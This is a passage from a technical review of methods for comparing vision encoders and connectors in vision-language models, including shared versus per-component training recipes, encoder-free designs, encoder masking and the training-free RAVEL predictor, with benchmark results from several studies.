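Lee and colleagues also trained connectors for four Qwen3 models, using an identical recipe. The 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B models scored 31.9, 41.3, 45.3 and 43.4 on MMMU-Pro. In every run, the training loss stayed level for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply. The drop came around step 700 of 2,048 for the 8B and 14B models and around step 1,100 for the 32B model, which left the 32B model less time to improve afterwards. The researchers think this may explain why its final loss was higher than the 14B model's. The two models' MMMU-Pro scores are within the margin of error of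 each other, but a comparison that stopped at step 1,000 could have made the 32B model look far worse than it is.

The reinforcement learning stage also helped some backbones more than others. It added 5.7 points to the 8B model and 0.8 to the 14B model, which reduced the 14B model's lead from 8.9 points to 4.0. The effect of a training recipe can evidently still depend on the component when both pretrained models are frozen.

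### What the connector can and cannot pass on

Encoder comparisons face the same difficulty. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing CLIP with a larger encoder, DFN-CLIP, lowered general question-answering scores by 2.5 points without connector pretraining and raised them by 1.2 with it. The models were fine-tuned afterwards, so they were not fully frozen, but a frozen comparison relies even more on the connector. The connector's capacity also matters. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), replacing a linear connector with a two-layer MLP raised the average score from 77.2 to 78.1.

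One way to limit the connector's influence is to make it as simple as possible. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used a single linear layer to connect frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen 6-billion-parameter language model. They reasoned that if a linear map is enough to produce good captions, the two models must already represent images and text in similar ways. They compared CLIP with an NF-ResNet, trained to assign images to named categories, and BEIT, trained only to fill in hidden parts of images. On the COCO caption benchmark, CLIP scored 54.9 on a variant of the CIDEr metric, the NF-ResNet 36.2 and BEIT 22.3.

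BEIT's features gave GPT-J some information about the images. With them, GPT-J named the right animal in only 13% of animal photographs, compared with 59% with CLIP's features, but its wrong guesses were about as closely related to the right animal in both cases. On VQAv2, however, when each question came with four worked examples, the system scored 31.7% with BEIT's features, lower than the 37.0% GPT-J scored with no image at all.

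BEIT's caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 after further training on image classification. Merullo and colleagues conclude that training on verbal categories makes features easier to transfer to a language model. A frozen comparison may therefore favour encoders whose features are organised by the categories that words name, even if another encoder preserves as much of the image in a different form. Linear classifiers applied directly to the features also found less fine-grained information in BEIT's than in those of the other two encoders, which suggests that BEIT may preserve less of the image. But a linear classifier, like a linear connector, finds only information that a linear function can extract, so neither test can establish how much information BEIT's features contain.

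The number of visual tokens also differed, with 196 for BEIT, 144 for CLIP and 2 for the NF-ResNet. This could have lowered the NF-ResNet's score but does not explain BEIT's low score. The LeVLJEPA results show that good zero-shot matching with text does not guarantee a good frozen score. They provide little evidence about encoders such as BEIT, since all three trained encoders in that study had learned from captions.

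### Do frozen rankings hold after full training?

Training the pretrained models would probably change how some encoders rank. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), fine-tuning only the language backbone improved accuracy on every tested property of diagrams, which suggests that the backbone had left some of the encoder's information unused. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) likewise reports that freezing a text-only backbone seems to limit how well it understands other kinds of input. If the unused share is larger for some encoders than for others, training the backbone will change their order. Training the encoders may change the order again, since some encoders in *Cambrian-1* (2024) gained much more from being trained than others did.

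Kar, Tonioni and colleagues (2024) test this view indirectly in *BRAVE*, using eight encoders and the language backbone FlanT5-XL. Their connector is a Q-Former, which uses attention to condense the encoder's features into 32 visual tokens. They trained it on 100 million image-text pairs with both pretrained models frozen. They then kept training only the connector for captioning, but for question answering they also fine-tuned the backbone because this improved the scores.

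The two sets of rankings agree fairly well. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 between captioning and VQAv2 and 0.79 between captioning and GQA. It was only 0.56 between captioning and MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse. The two setups differ in task as well as in what is frozen, so either difference could explain the disagreements. Eight encoders are also a small sample.

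In Kar and colleagues' study, DINOv2 trailed CLIP by 3.1 points on VQAv2, compared with 9.0 in the Prismatic runs at the same image resolution. Their connector for DINOv2 was trained on 100 million pairs, while Prismatic's had no alignment stage. The longer connector training may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also used different connectors and language backbones.

The evidence from Yang and colleagues is less favourable to frozen comparisons. For each of their 70 encoders, they used limited compute to train a connector on captions, keeping both pretrained models frozen, and checked how well its final loss predicted the benchmark scores of the fully trained models. The rank correlations were only 0.34 with Qwen3, 0.43 with Qwen2.5 and 0.27 with SmolLM2. They got higher correlations, from 0.57 to 0.67, by training a linear layer between the frozen models and testing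 whether it could match images with their captions.

Noise in the final scores cannot be the main reason for the weak correlations, because the team's own measure, which involves no connector, had correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 with the same scores. However, caption loss differs from accuracy on questions, so a frozen question-answering test like that of Kuhn and colleagues might predict the final ranking better. Testing this would require training the same encoders both ways and comparing their accuracy on the same questions, which neither Kar and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did.

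## The view that each component needs its own best training

A developer choosing an encoder will normally try to train the finished model well, so she needs to compare encoders using the best recipe for each. Advocates of separate tuning argue that a shared recipe cannot provide this comparison, whether or not the pretrained models stay frozen, and that the resulting errors are hard to notice. A run with an unsuitable learning rate usually finishes normally, with a falling loss and a plausible score, so the problem shows up only when she tries other settings.

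Brown and colleagues added a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language backbone of 1.7 billion parameters and varied only the learning rate on the vision side. At 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the rate used for the rest of the model, the average score on 16 visual benchmarks was 38.8, 43.5, 46.1 and 42.9. A model with no encoder scored 39.8 in the same setup, so someone who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that this encoder was worse than none.

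### One budget for all the training

Brown and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested what a vision encoder contributes. They compared a model with a pretrained encoder, one with the same encoder trained from random weights together with the language backbone, and one with no encoder, in which a single linear layer turns squares of pixels directly into input vectors for the backbone.

They trained every part themselves. The language backbones use the Qwen3 architectures with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the encoder is a 27-layer vision transformer with 0.4 billion parameters, and the connector is a single linear layer. They trained all designs on the same web text and image-caption pairs, and 70% of the training sequences contain only text. Each image is 224 pixels wide and becomes 256 visual tokens.

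Most comparisons count only the training that involves both images and text, so the encoder's own pretraining costs nothing. It can be very expensive, since SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text samples. Brown and colleagues instead hold the lifetime compute constant:

C_lifetime = Σ C_s, summed over all training stages s

C_s is the computation in stage s, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The sum includes any pretraining of the encoder, any text-only training of the backbone and the joint training on images and text. For example, if the budget is 10.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs and encoder pretraining uses 1.54 × 10²¹, about 8.9 × 10²¹ remain for joint training. A model whose encoder starts from random weights can use the whole budget for joint training. A model with no encoder to run processes more tokens for the same number of FLOPs.

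Instruction tuning does not count towards the budget because every model receives the same amount. It consists of three passes through Cambrian-7M, a collection of visual questions and other instructions, with images enlarged to 448 pixels and represented by 1,024 visual tokens. The team then averages each model's scores on 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and visual perception.

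This design only partly follows the best-recipe view. Each model can divide its budget among stages differently, but all of them use the same optimiser, and those with the same backbone size use the same peak learning rate. The team checked some of these shared settings in separate experiments, and those checks are the most useful evidence for the view.

### What the encoder contributes

The team pretrained encoders with four methods, using the same amount of compute for each. MetaCLIP matches images with captions, WebSSL learns from images alone, and Cap and CapPa learn by writing captions. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's features before joint training. The last two columns give the average score on the 16 benchmarks at equal lifetime compute.

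| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | 1.7B backbone | 4B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | – | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| WebSSL | 61.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 73.0 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | – |

Pretraining the encoder brought no clear benefit with the 1.7B backbone. With the 4B backbone, the encoder trained from random weights beat the pretrained ones by at least 3 points, but the way the budget was split explains some of that lead. Encoder pretraining took 15% of the budget at 1.7B and 27% at 4B, and shares above 15% had already lowered the final score in the 1.7B experiments. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to the score, as WebSSL had the lowest accuracy and the highest score of the four pretrained encoders.

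Encoder-free models did worse than models with an encoder at every budget. The gap was 4.1 to 6.4 points at 1.7B, and at 4B it shrank from 6.8 to 2.8 points as training lengthened. The gap was largest on questions that require reading text or charts, while scores on language benchmarks were about equal.

Removing the encoder also removes 0.4 billion parameters, so Brown and colleagues added that many to the encoder-free backbone. At equal compute, the enlarged versions scored 38.6 to 38.8, no better than the ordinary encoder-free model at 39.0 and below the model with an encoder at 44.4. Larger backbones process fewer tokens for the same compute, but even with equal tokens the encoder-free model needed about twice the encoder's parameters to catch up. They conclude that vision benefits from parameters that only visual tokens use.

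Those parameters can work inside the language backbone instead of in a separate encoder. The team moved them there as extra modules that process only visual tokens. Modules in the first eight layers gave a score of 45.0, as good as the encoder's. The same number of parameters in the last eight layers gave 35.1, lower than the score with no extra modules. Researchers who tested only the late placement would have rejected a design that works in the early layers.

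Image size made a similar difference. The team replaced the encoder-free model's linear input layer with a small four-layer network. On 224-pixel images, the average fell from 39.0 to 35.9. But when the network compressed 640-pixel images into the same 256 tokens, the model tied with the encoder-based one at 40.2. That comparison used longer pretraining and no extra visual tokens during instruction tuning. The encoder still used 224-pixel images, so the comparison was not fair to it, but the result does show that an image size that suits one design can be wrong for another.

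### When pretraining costs nothing

Lifetime compute is a suitable measure for an organisation that trains everything itself, but most developers download their encoder and spend no compute on pretraining it. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every 1.7B model received the same joint training, 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, however long its encoder had been pretrained. Raising MetaCLIP's pretraining from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs improved its ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, under a more thorough test than the one in the table above, but the full model's average benchmark score fell from 43.2 to 41.6. A model whose encoder was trained from random weights scored 43.5.

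The team considered whether joint training had damaged the pretrained features by changing them too fast. Training the encoder at a tenth of the learning rate gave 43.1, almost the same as before, so the learning rate does not explain the result.

They also started from a pretrained language backbone, which is closer to how most vision-language models are built. They trained a 1.7B model on a trillion tokens of text, then added vision and continued training with about a third as much compute as the text stage. This comparison also didn't count the compute used to pretrain MetaCLIP.

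| Design | Shared learning rate | Best rate tried | Rates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision modules in early layers | 50.1 | 50.1 | 2 |
| Encoder from random weights | 48.6 | 49.4 | 2 |
| MetaCLIP encoder | 43.5 | 46.1 | 4 |
| Encoder-free | 39.8 | – | 1 |

The ranking stays the same after tuning, but the new encoder's lead over MetaCLIP shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.3. More than a third of the lead at the shared rate was therefore due to the recipe. Some of the remaining lead may also be due to the recipe, because the team tuned only one setting. For example, they froze MetaCLIP for the first 4,000 steps while its new connector adjusted, and report no other duration.

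In this setting, encoder-free models trailed the encoder by 8.8 points at the shared rate, compared with 3.9 when vision was part of training from the start.

### The dispute over encoder-free models

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found no inherent advantage in using an encoder. They trained 457 models of several designs from scratch and compared them mainly by validation loss, averaged over image captions, documents mixing text and images, and plain text. Encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes and about equally well at larger ones. After instruction tuning, an encoder-free model of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on five question-answering benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for one with an encoder.

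Shukor and colleagues tested encoder learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 times the backbone's. After instruction tuning, these gave 34.8%, 38.8% and 38.5% respectively, so they chose 0.01. But they did not report testing the backbone's full rate on encoders trained from scratch.

Brown and colleagues tested their suspicion about the learning rate by repeating the comparison with a 1-billion-parameter backbone and including the full rate. They also varied the captions. Their own experiments use captions that another model rewrote to describe each image, whereas Shukor and colleagues used alt-text, the text attached to an image on the web. In the table, lower caption loss is better, and the long runs used twice as much compute as the short ones.

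| Captions | Encoder's learning rate | Caption loss, short | Caption loss, long | Score, short | Score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | Full | 1.229 | 1.096 | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Rewritten | 0.1 × | 1.347 | 1.211 | 30.6 | 32.8 |
| Rewritten | 0.01 × | 1.372 | 1.230 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Rewritten | No encoder | 1.388 | 1.243 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Alt-text | Full | 3.167 | 2.826 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
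| Alt-text | 0.01 × | 3.291 | 3.167 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| Alt-text | No encoder | 3.247 | 3.126 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

With rewritten captions and long training, the encoder's lead over the encoder-free model was 5.3 points at the full rate, 1.8 at a tenth and 0.2 at a hundredth. Most of the lead disappeared between the full rate and a tenth of it, just outside the range that Shukor and colleagues had tested. Instruction tuning used the full rate for every encoder, but this did not repair the earlier undertraining.

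Alt-text delayed the encoder's advantage but did not remove it. The two designs had the same caption loss early in training, but by the end of the long run the encoder led by 8.2 points on the benchmarks. With alt-text and the lowest rate, the encoder-free model was ahead by about 0.04 on caption loss, which reproduced the 2025 finding, but the encoder still scored 1.2 points higher on the benchmarks.

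Averaging the three losses made the encoder's benefit harder to see. The loss on plain text does not depend on vision, and the loss on mixed documents hardly differed between designs. If two designs differ only in caption loss, by δ, their average differs by δ/3, which small differences in the text losses can easily hide. In one pair of 1.7B models, the averaged losses were equal although the encoder led by 4.8 points on the benchmarks. Caption loss alone had a correlation of −0.96 with the benchmark scores across all the designs.

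Averaging cannot explain everything, though, because Shukor and colleagues also saw a small encoder-free advantage after instruction tuning, where they measured accuracy directly. The learning rate is the more likely cause there, but the evidence is indirect. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raised accuracy by 3.9 points in their experiments but lowered it by 1.6 to 1.8 points in Brown and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Shukor and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser throughout, while Brown and colleagues trained most weights with a newer one, Muon. A full-rate run in the original setup would settle the question. Brown and colleagues say only that the earlier finding "may reflect" an undertrained encoder.

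The two groups also got opposite results with pretrained encoders. Shukor and colleagues raised accuracy from 43.5% to 53.8% by training a pretrained CLIP encoder at a hundredth of the full rate, whereas the other group's MetaCLIP encoder did best at three times the shared rate. The best rate depends on so much else in the experiment that copying it from another laboratory is risky.

The dispute is also a problem for advocates of separate tuning, because Shukor and colleagues did tune the encoder. The best of the three rates they tried was the middle one, which normally suggests that a search has covered the right range.

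### Which layer to connect

An encoder is a stack of layers, and a connector can take its input from any of them. *Perception Encoder* tested three layers of its 50-layer encoder with a 3-billion-parameter language backbone. The caption column uses CIDEr, and the other task columns are percentages.

| Layer | Documents and charts | Captions | General questions | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
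| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 75.9 |

Moving the connector from the last layer to layer 47 raised scores on documents and charts by 9.3 points and lowered scores on captions by 1.0. This is probably because the last few layers specialise in the encoder's original task of producing one summary vector to match with a caption. Other encoders behave similarly but to different degrees. DINOv2's performance on questions about text in images peaks in the middle of the network and drops sharply towards the end.

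A uniform rule such as "always use the last layer" therefore hurts some encoders much more than others. Using the same layer number for all would be no better, because encoders differ in depth. When the team compared its encoder with rivals, it searched for the best layer of each one and then trained a new two-layer MLP connector. The layer was the only setting it tuned separately for each encoder.

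The team also removed the need to choose a layer for its own encoder. It discarded the last three layers and trained the rest together with a language model on 70 million examples, after which the last remaining layer was the best one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language backbone and 1,024 visual tokens, this raised the average on documents and charts from 60.8 to 72.4, compared with 63.3 for a SigLIP 2 encoder. The 72.4 is the relevant score for a developer choosing between released encoders, since the released encoder includes the extra training. The 60.8 is fairer for comparing pretraining methods, because SigLIP 2 did not receive those 70 million examples.

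### Unequal searches and their cost

Unequal searches can distort a comparison even when the researchers are impartial, because each additional run raises the expected best score. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. On average, the best of two runs will be 0.56 points above the mean, and the best of eight will be 1.42 points above it. A component given eight runs would appear almost a point better than an identical one given two.

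Brown and colleagues are open to this criticism. Their standard encoder was the best of eight shapes and sizes at 1.7B, and they chose the ratio of text to images using a model with that encoder. They acknowledge that mixtures tuned for each design remain underexplored. But their main finding does not depend on choosing the best encoder. The weakest of the eight, with 50 million parameters, scored 41.1, while the best encoder-free model at the same compute and image size scored 40.5. That difference is small, but the other seven encoders all scored at least 42.1.

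Researchers can reduce the bias by giving every component the same number of attempts, choosing settings on separate validation questions and repeating the winning runs with new seeds. These steps add compute to a method that already needs a lot of it. Testing every combination of five learning rates, three layers and two image sizes takes 30 runs per component, or 90 with three seeds each. The learning-rate test with a pretrained language backbone took 12 runs across five designs. Each run added about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs to the text-only training they shared. Testing this one setting therefore added roughly 4.7 × 10²² FLOPs, three times the lifetime compute of one finished model.

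Tuning on small models takes less compute, but the best choice may change with size. Brown and colleagues repeated their encoder-size comparison at 4B and found that the same size worked best. They also tried the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder with a 6.4B backbone, where it did as well as an encoder four times larger. These checks give some support for choosing encoder size on small models, but little evidence about learning rates or layers.

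### Training from scratch and swapping checkpoints

The more basic objection is that the experiments of Brown and colleagues test something different from an ordinary component swap. In most of them, the encoder, connector and backbone are trained together from random weights over tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. No already trained backbone has to be adapted to an unfamiliar encoder, and the connector gets plenty of training to fit both. Retraining the connector after a swap under the LLaVA-1.5 recipe uses about 1.2 million examples. An encoder that does well with long joint training could still do badly under that recipe, and an encoder with random weights would be useless if the recipe kept it frozen.

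Their experiment with a pretrained language backbone comes closer, but it still continues training for the equivalent of 333 billion tokens. In smaller, shorter runs with a 1-billion-parameter backbone and about 25 billion token-equivalents of joint training, pretrained encoders scored 28.7 and 29.2, depending on their captions, and an encoder trained from random weights scored 28.6. Pretraining gave little or no advantage even in these shorter runs, though they were still far longer than most swap experiments can run.

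The pretrained encoders in the study learned from the same images used in the joint training. This isolates the effect of pretraining as a separate stage, but it removes one of the main reasons to download an encoder, which is that it was trained on images the developer does not have. Brown and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a benefit from released encoders trained on additional data. A developer choosing between CLIP and SigLIP 2 for an existing language model would still have to test both checkpoints and tune the connector's training for each.

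## The view that components can be compared without retraining

If retraining distorts a comparison and takes a lot of compute, the obvious remedy is to measure the components without it. Measuring finished networks involves no learning rate that might favor one candidate and no seed that might produce an unlucky run. It also takes little enough compute to cover every released encoder. By contrast, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 GPU-hours to train 31 models in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, or roughly 645 per model.

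Researchers have tried to compare components without retraining in three ways. Some switch off one encoder in a trained model that has several. Others train an encoder with a small stand-in for the language backbone and then move it to the real one, which reduces retraining but does not eliminate it. Still others predict the final score from the features of the untrained combination.

### Masking one encoder in a finished model

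Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, studied models that contain two to five encoders. One of their main examples is Eagle-X5, which joins Vicuna-7B to five encoders: CLIP; ConvNeXt, a convolutional network also trained to match images with captions; EVA-02, a vision transformer; Pix2Struct, trained to parse screenshots; and SAM, trained to outline objects. Their procedure has three steps:

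1. Test the finished model with all its encoders.
2. Replace one encoder's output with zeros, change nothing else, and test again.
3. Divide the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy.

The result is the conditional utilization rate of encoder E:

u(E) = [acc(all encoders) − acc(all except E)] / acc(all encoders)

A rate of 1 means that the model loses all its accuracy without encoder E, 0 means that E makes no difference, and a negative rate means that the model does better without it. For example, Eagle-X5 averages 64.9 over four groups of benchmarks: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and visual perception. Masking EVA-02 lowers the average by about 12%, to 57.1, so EVA-02's rate is about 0.12.

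The rates depend on the task. In Eagle-X4 8B Plus, a related model with four encoders, EVA-02 had a rate of 93% on text and charts. On general and knowledge questions, most models had much lower rates, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that the encoders are largely interchangeable there. Some encoders lowered performance. In Cambrian-1 8B, SigLIP had a rate of −16% on visual perception, and masking it raised the model's overall average from 63.0 to 65.3. Eagle-X5 kept 96% of its score with only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt active.

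Masking can test all 32 on-off combinations of Eagle-X5's encoders without any training. But it applies only to encoders already in the model, so it cannot evaluate a new candidate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates describe redundancy after training and do not help designers choose encoders in advance.

### A masked encoder is not an absent one

Eagle joins the encoders' feature vectors end to end before they enter the connector. The connector's first matrix therefore has one block of columns for each encoder, and its first step is a sum:

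W₁x + b₁ = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + A₃x₃ + A₄x₄ + A₅x₅ + b₁

Here x₁ to x₅ are the five encoders' features for one position in the image, and A₁ to A₅ are the blocks of W₁. Masking the second encoder removes A₂x₂ and leaves the other terms unchanged. If x₂ has mean μ₂, the sum shifts by −A₂μ₂ on average, and the language backbone receives visual tokens unlike any it was trained on. A model trained without the second encoder would have learned different values for the remaining blocks and for b₁. The masked score therefore reflects both the loss of the encoder's information and the damage from unfamiliar input.

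That damage can be severe. When Wang and colleagues masked only EVA-02 in Eagle-X4 8B Plus, the score on general questions fell from 66.5 to 11.0. With all four encoders masked it was 25.6, so the model did worse with CLIP, ConvNeXt and Pix2Struct working than with no encoders at all. Ding and colleagues trained a model with the same three kinds of encoder but a different language backbone, and it scored 65.6 on general questions. The three encoders clearly supply useful information, but the masked model could not use it.

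The measured effect of removing an encoder also depends on what replaces its features. Wang and colleagues kept only EVA-02 in Eagle-X4 8B Plus and replaced the other encoders' features with either zeros or their mean. On TextVQA, the full model scored 66.3, the version with zeros 10.7 and the version with means 66.0. They interpret the result with means as further evidence of redundancy and regard zeros as the stricter test. But a loss of 84% and a loss of almost nothing cannot both measure what the other three encoders contribute. Using the mean probably causes less damage because it keeps the connector's input closer to what it saw in training. It may also be too lenient a test, because a model that Ding and colleagues trained with EVA-02 alone scored 52.0 on text and charts, compared with 67.0 for all five encoders.

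### Thirty-one subsets, each trained separately

Ding and colleagues tested masking directly by training a separate Eagle-X5 model for each of the 31 non-empty subsets of five encoders, all with the same recipe. They used 16 benchmarks in the same four groups as Wang and colleagues. The masked scores in this table are averages of the group scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Encoders kept | Masked | Retrained |
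|---|---|---|
| All five | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| ConvNeXt and EVA-02 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| CLIP and ConvNeXt | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| EVA-02 | 46.4 | 57.3 |
| CLIP | 39.1 | 54.3 |

When the other encoders are masked, the pair of CLIP and ConvNeXt scores almost 11 points lower than the pair of ConvNeXt and EVA-02. After retraining, the CLIP and ConvNeXt pair is the best of the ten possible pairs, scoring 62.28, compared with 62.54 for all five encoders. ConvNeXt alone scores 12.5 points lower than ConvNeXt and EVA-02 under masking, but only 0.5 points lower when each model is trained for the encoders it has.

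The team describes each encoder with two numbers, both taken from retrained models:

- Capacity(E) = score with E alone / score with all five
- Necessity(E) = score with all five − score with all except E

An encoder with high Capacity and low Necessity works well on its own but is easy to replace when the others are present.

| Encoder | Capacity | Necessity (points) | Loss when masked (points) |
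|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.980 | 2.44 | 6.5 |
| EVA-02 | 0.917 | 1.02 | 7.9 |
| CLIP | 0.869 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| Pix2Struct | 0.840 | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| SAM | 0.706 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

For CLIP, Pix2Struct and SAM, masking and retraining agree to within about 0.3 points. For the two encoders the finished model relies on most, masking exaggerates the loss, by a factor of 2.7 for ConvNeXt and almost 8 for EVA-02. This would be expected if the other encoders can provide much of what EVA-02 provides, but only when training lets the connector and language backbone adapt. Ding and colleagues caution that the two kinds of loss measure different things, and they compare only the rankings, in which EVA-02 comes first under masking and ConvNeXt comes first under retraining.

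The rank correlation between the two methods is 0.82, but five encoders in random order would reach that about one time in 15. The value also depends on a tie, because EVA-02 and Pix2Struct both have a Necessity of 1.02. A difference of 0.01 would change the correlation to 0.90 if it favoured EVA-02, or to 0.70 if it favoured Pix2Struct. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about masking in general. The 11-point error on the pair of CLIP and ConvNeXt is far more informative, because noise could not plausibly account for it.

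### How far the retrained scores can be trusted

Ding and colleagues trained each subset of encoders once, so the smaller differences between scores are uncertain. They advise against combining the two encoders with the highest Capacity, because ConvNeXt and EVA-02 score 61.77 together while CLIP and ConvNeXt score 62.28. A gap of 0.5 points between two single runs cannot support that rule by itself, but the other subsets add a little evidence. Adding CLIP to the eight subsets that contain ConvNeXt but not CLIP raises the score by an average of 0.40 points. Adding EVA-02 to the eight that contain ConvNeXt but not EVA-02 raises it by an average of 0.18. CLIP therefore seems to be a slightly better partner for ConvNeXt than EVA-02.

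The same averages show how unstable a single Necessity value can be. EVA-02's value of 1.02 comes from the most favourable of those eight comparisons. In the least favourable, adding EVA-02 to CLIP and ConvNeXt lowered the score by 0.36. All five Necessity values also depend on the same run with all encoders, so an unusually good or bad result there would shift them all by the same amount.

ConvNeXt's first place is much safer. The 16 subsets that include it all score at least 61.30, and the 15 without it all score at most 60.10, a gap that one lucky run could not produce.

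It is less clear whether ConvNeXt did best because of its training method. It has 846 million parameters, while CLIP, EVA-02 and SAM have just over 300 million each. CLIP also received images 448 pixels wide, compared with 1024 for the others. The smaller images may partly explain why CLIP on its own scored 40.7 on text and charts while ConvNeXt scored 66.3, although SAM scored only 11.9 with the larger images.

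The connector changes with the subset as well. Its input is between 1024 and 7680 numbers wide, and its output is always 4096 wide. If its hidden layer is also 4096 wide, as in the usual design, the connector has about 21.0 million weights with the narrowest input and 48.2 million with the widest, a factor of 2.3. Removing an encoder therefore also removes part of the connector, yet the training recipe stays the same. A larger connector might raise the score of the bigger subsets, or it might need more training than the recipe provides. The study cannot separate these effects from the encoders' own contributions. Its stated conclusions also cover only models that join features end to end, use Vicuna-7B and draw on these five encoders.

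Wang and colleagues had retrained three subsets, with different results. Their retrained models scored lower than the masked ones when four encoders remained (62.1 against 64.7) and when ConvNeXt and EVA-02 remained (61.0 against 62.5). They suggest that training with more encoders gives the model knowledge that it keeps after masking. However, Ding and colleagues' retrained model with all five encoders scored 62.5, while the model that Wang and colleagues masked scored 64.9. Some of the apparent benefit of training with more encoders may therefore come from differences in training or evaluation between the full model and the retrained ones.

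For EVA-02 alone, the retrained score was 51.6 in one study and 57.3 in the other, even though both teams followed the Eagle design and used largely the same benchmarks. This 5.7-point gap is more than twice the largest Necessity value. Retraining avoids the damage caused by masking, but scores for the same encoder can still differ considerably between teams.

### A small stand-in for the language backbone

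Most of the compute in training a vision-language model goes into running the language backbone. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025), Yue, Singla and colleagues reduce this compute by building a small surrogate from the early layers of a large language model. They train the vision encoder with the surrogate, then plug it into the large model without further training. The large model can use the encoder's visual tokens because it shares with the surrogate the layers that process them first. They report that this cuts total training cost by about 45% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

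The method moves the retraining to a surrogate model that needs less compute. The vision side still has to learn to produce suitable input, so its result can depend on the learning rate, data and seed used with the surrogate. Comparing several encoders this way would require repeating that training for each one, and would assume that encoders rank the same way with the surrogate as with the large model. A language backbone from another family would need its own surrogate, since the shared early layers make the transfer possible.

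### Predicting the score from the features

RAVEL, the method proposed by Yang and colleagues, trains nothing. It relies on the idea that an encoder suits a language backbone if images with similar features have captions that are also similar inside the backbone. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 images with captions. Run the images through the encoder and keep the feature vector of every patch. Run the captions through the language backbone and average the vectors from its second-to-last layer over each caption.
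2. Whiten the image vectors and the text vectors separately, then scale every vector to length 1.
3. For each image, find the 100 other images most similar to it. For each caption, find the 100 most similar captions.
4. Work out what share of the two lists coincides for each image-caption pair, and average this share over all pairs.

Whitening replaces each vector z by

(Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ(z − μ)

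where μ is the mean vector, the columns of U are the principal directions of variation, and Λ holds the variance along each direction. Dividing by the square root of the variance stops a few directions with large variance from dominating the comparison. The constant ε, set to 0.0001, prevents the opposite problem. A direction with a variance of 0.00000001, which is probably noise, would otherwise be multiplied by 10,000. With ε it is multiplied by about 100.

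To compare two images, the method finds the most similar patch in the second image for each patch in the first and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the mean of the two results. The final RAVEL score is

(1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

where n is the number of pairs, k is 100, and the two sets are the neighbour lists for pair i. Unrelated features would give a score of about 0.10, because each list contains 100 of the 999 other pairs.

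The method compares images with images and captions with captions, then checks whether the same pairs appear in both lists. It needs no connector because it never compares an image vector with a text vector. Rotating all of an encoder's features would make an old connector useless, but it leaves the similarities between images unchanged, so it does not affect the RAVEL score.

Yang and colleagues checked RAVEL against the benchmark scores of 210 trained models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.82 with Qwen3-1.7B, 0.90 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.83 with SmolLM2-1.7B. Most of the accuracy comes from whitening. An older version of the neighbour comparison, which used one averaged vector per image, had an average correlation of 0.19 across the three language backbones. Whitening raised this to 0.78, and comparing images patch by patch raised it to 0.85.

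*Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs* (2024) introduced an earlier method, which predicts performance from how well an encoder's features align with language and how well they match corresponding points in different images. Yang and colleagues note that it requires a trained connector, images with marked keypoints, and scores from some fully trained models. In their test, its predictions correlated with performance at 0.51 to 0.63, about the same as a test of how well the features alone classify images.

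They also built a predictor that learns from encoders whose scores are already known. With eight known encoders, its correlations on the others were 0.36 to 0.51, and with 64 they were 0.69 to 0.85. RAVEL does about as well as the 64-encoder version, or better, without using any known scores.

These results are the best evidence that components can be compared without retraining. If incidental differences in connector training largely determined the ranking, no measurement of untrained combinations could reach a correlation of 0.9. At least with this recipe, the features account for most of the ranking.

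But the 70 encoders in the test vary widely in size, and their scores with Qwen2.5 run from 26.9 to 55.0. Separating weak encoders from strong ones across such a range is much easier than choosing among the strongest. The ten best encoders with Qwen2.5 lie within 3.1 points of one another, so a high correlation over the whole pool is weak evidence that RAVEL can rank those ten. The reported accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the team compared whitening methods and other settings on the same pool of encoders.

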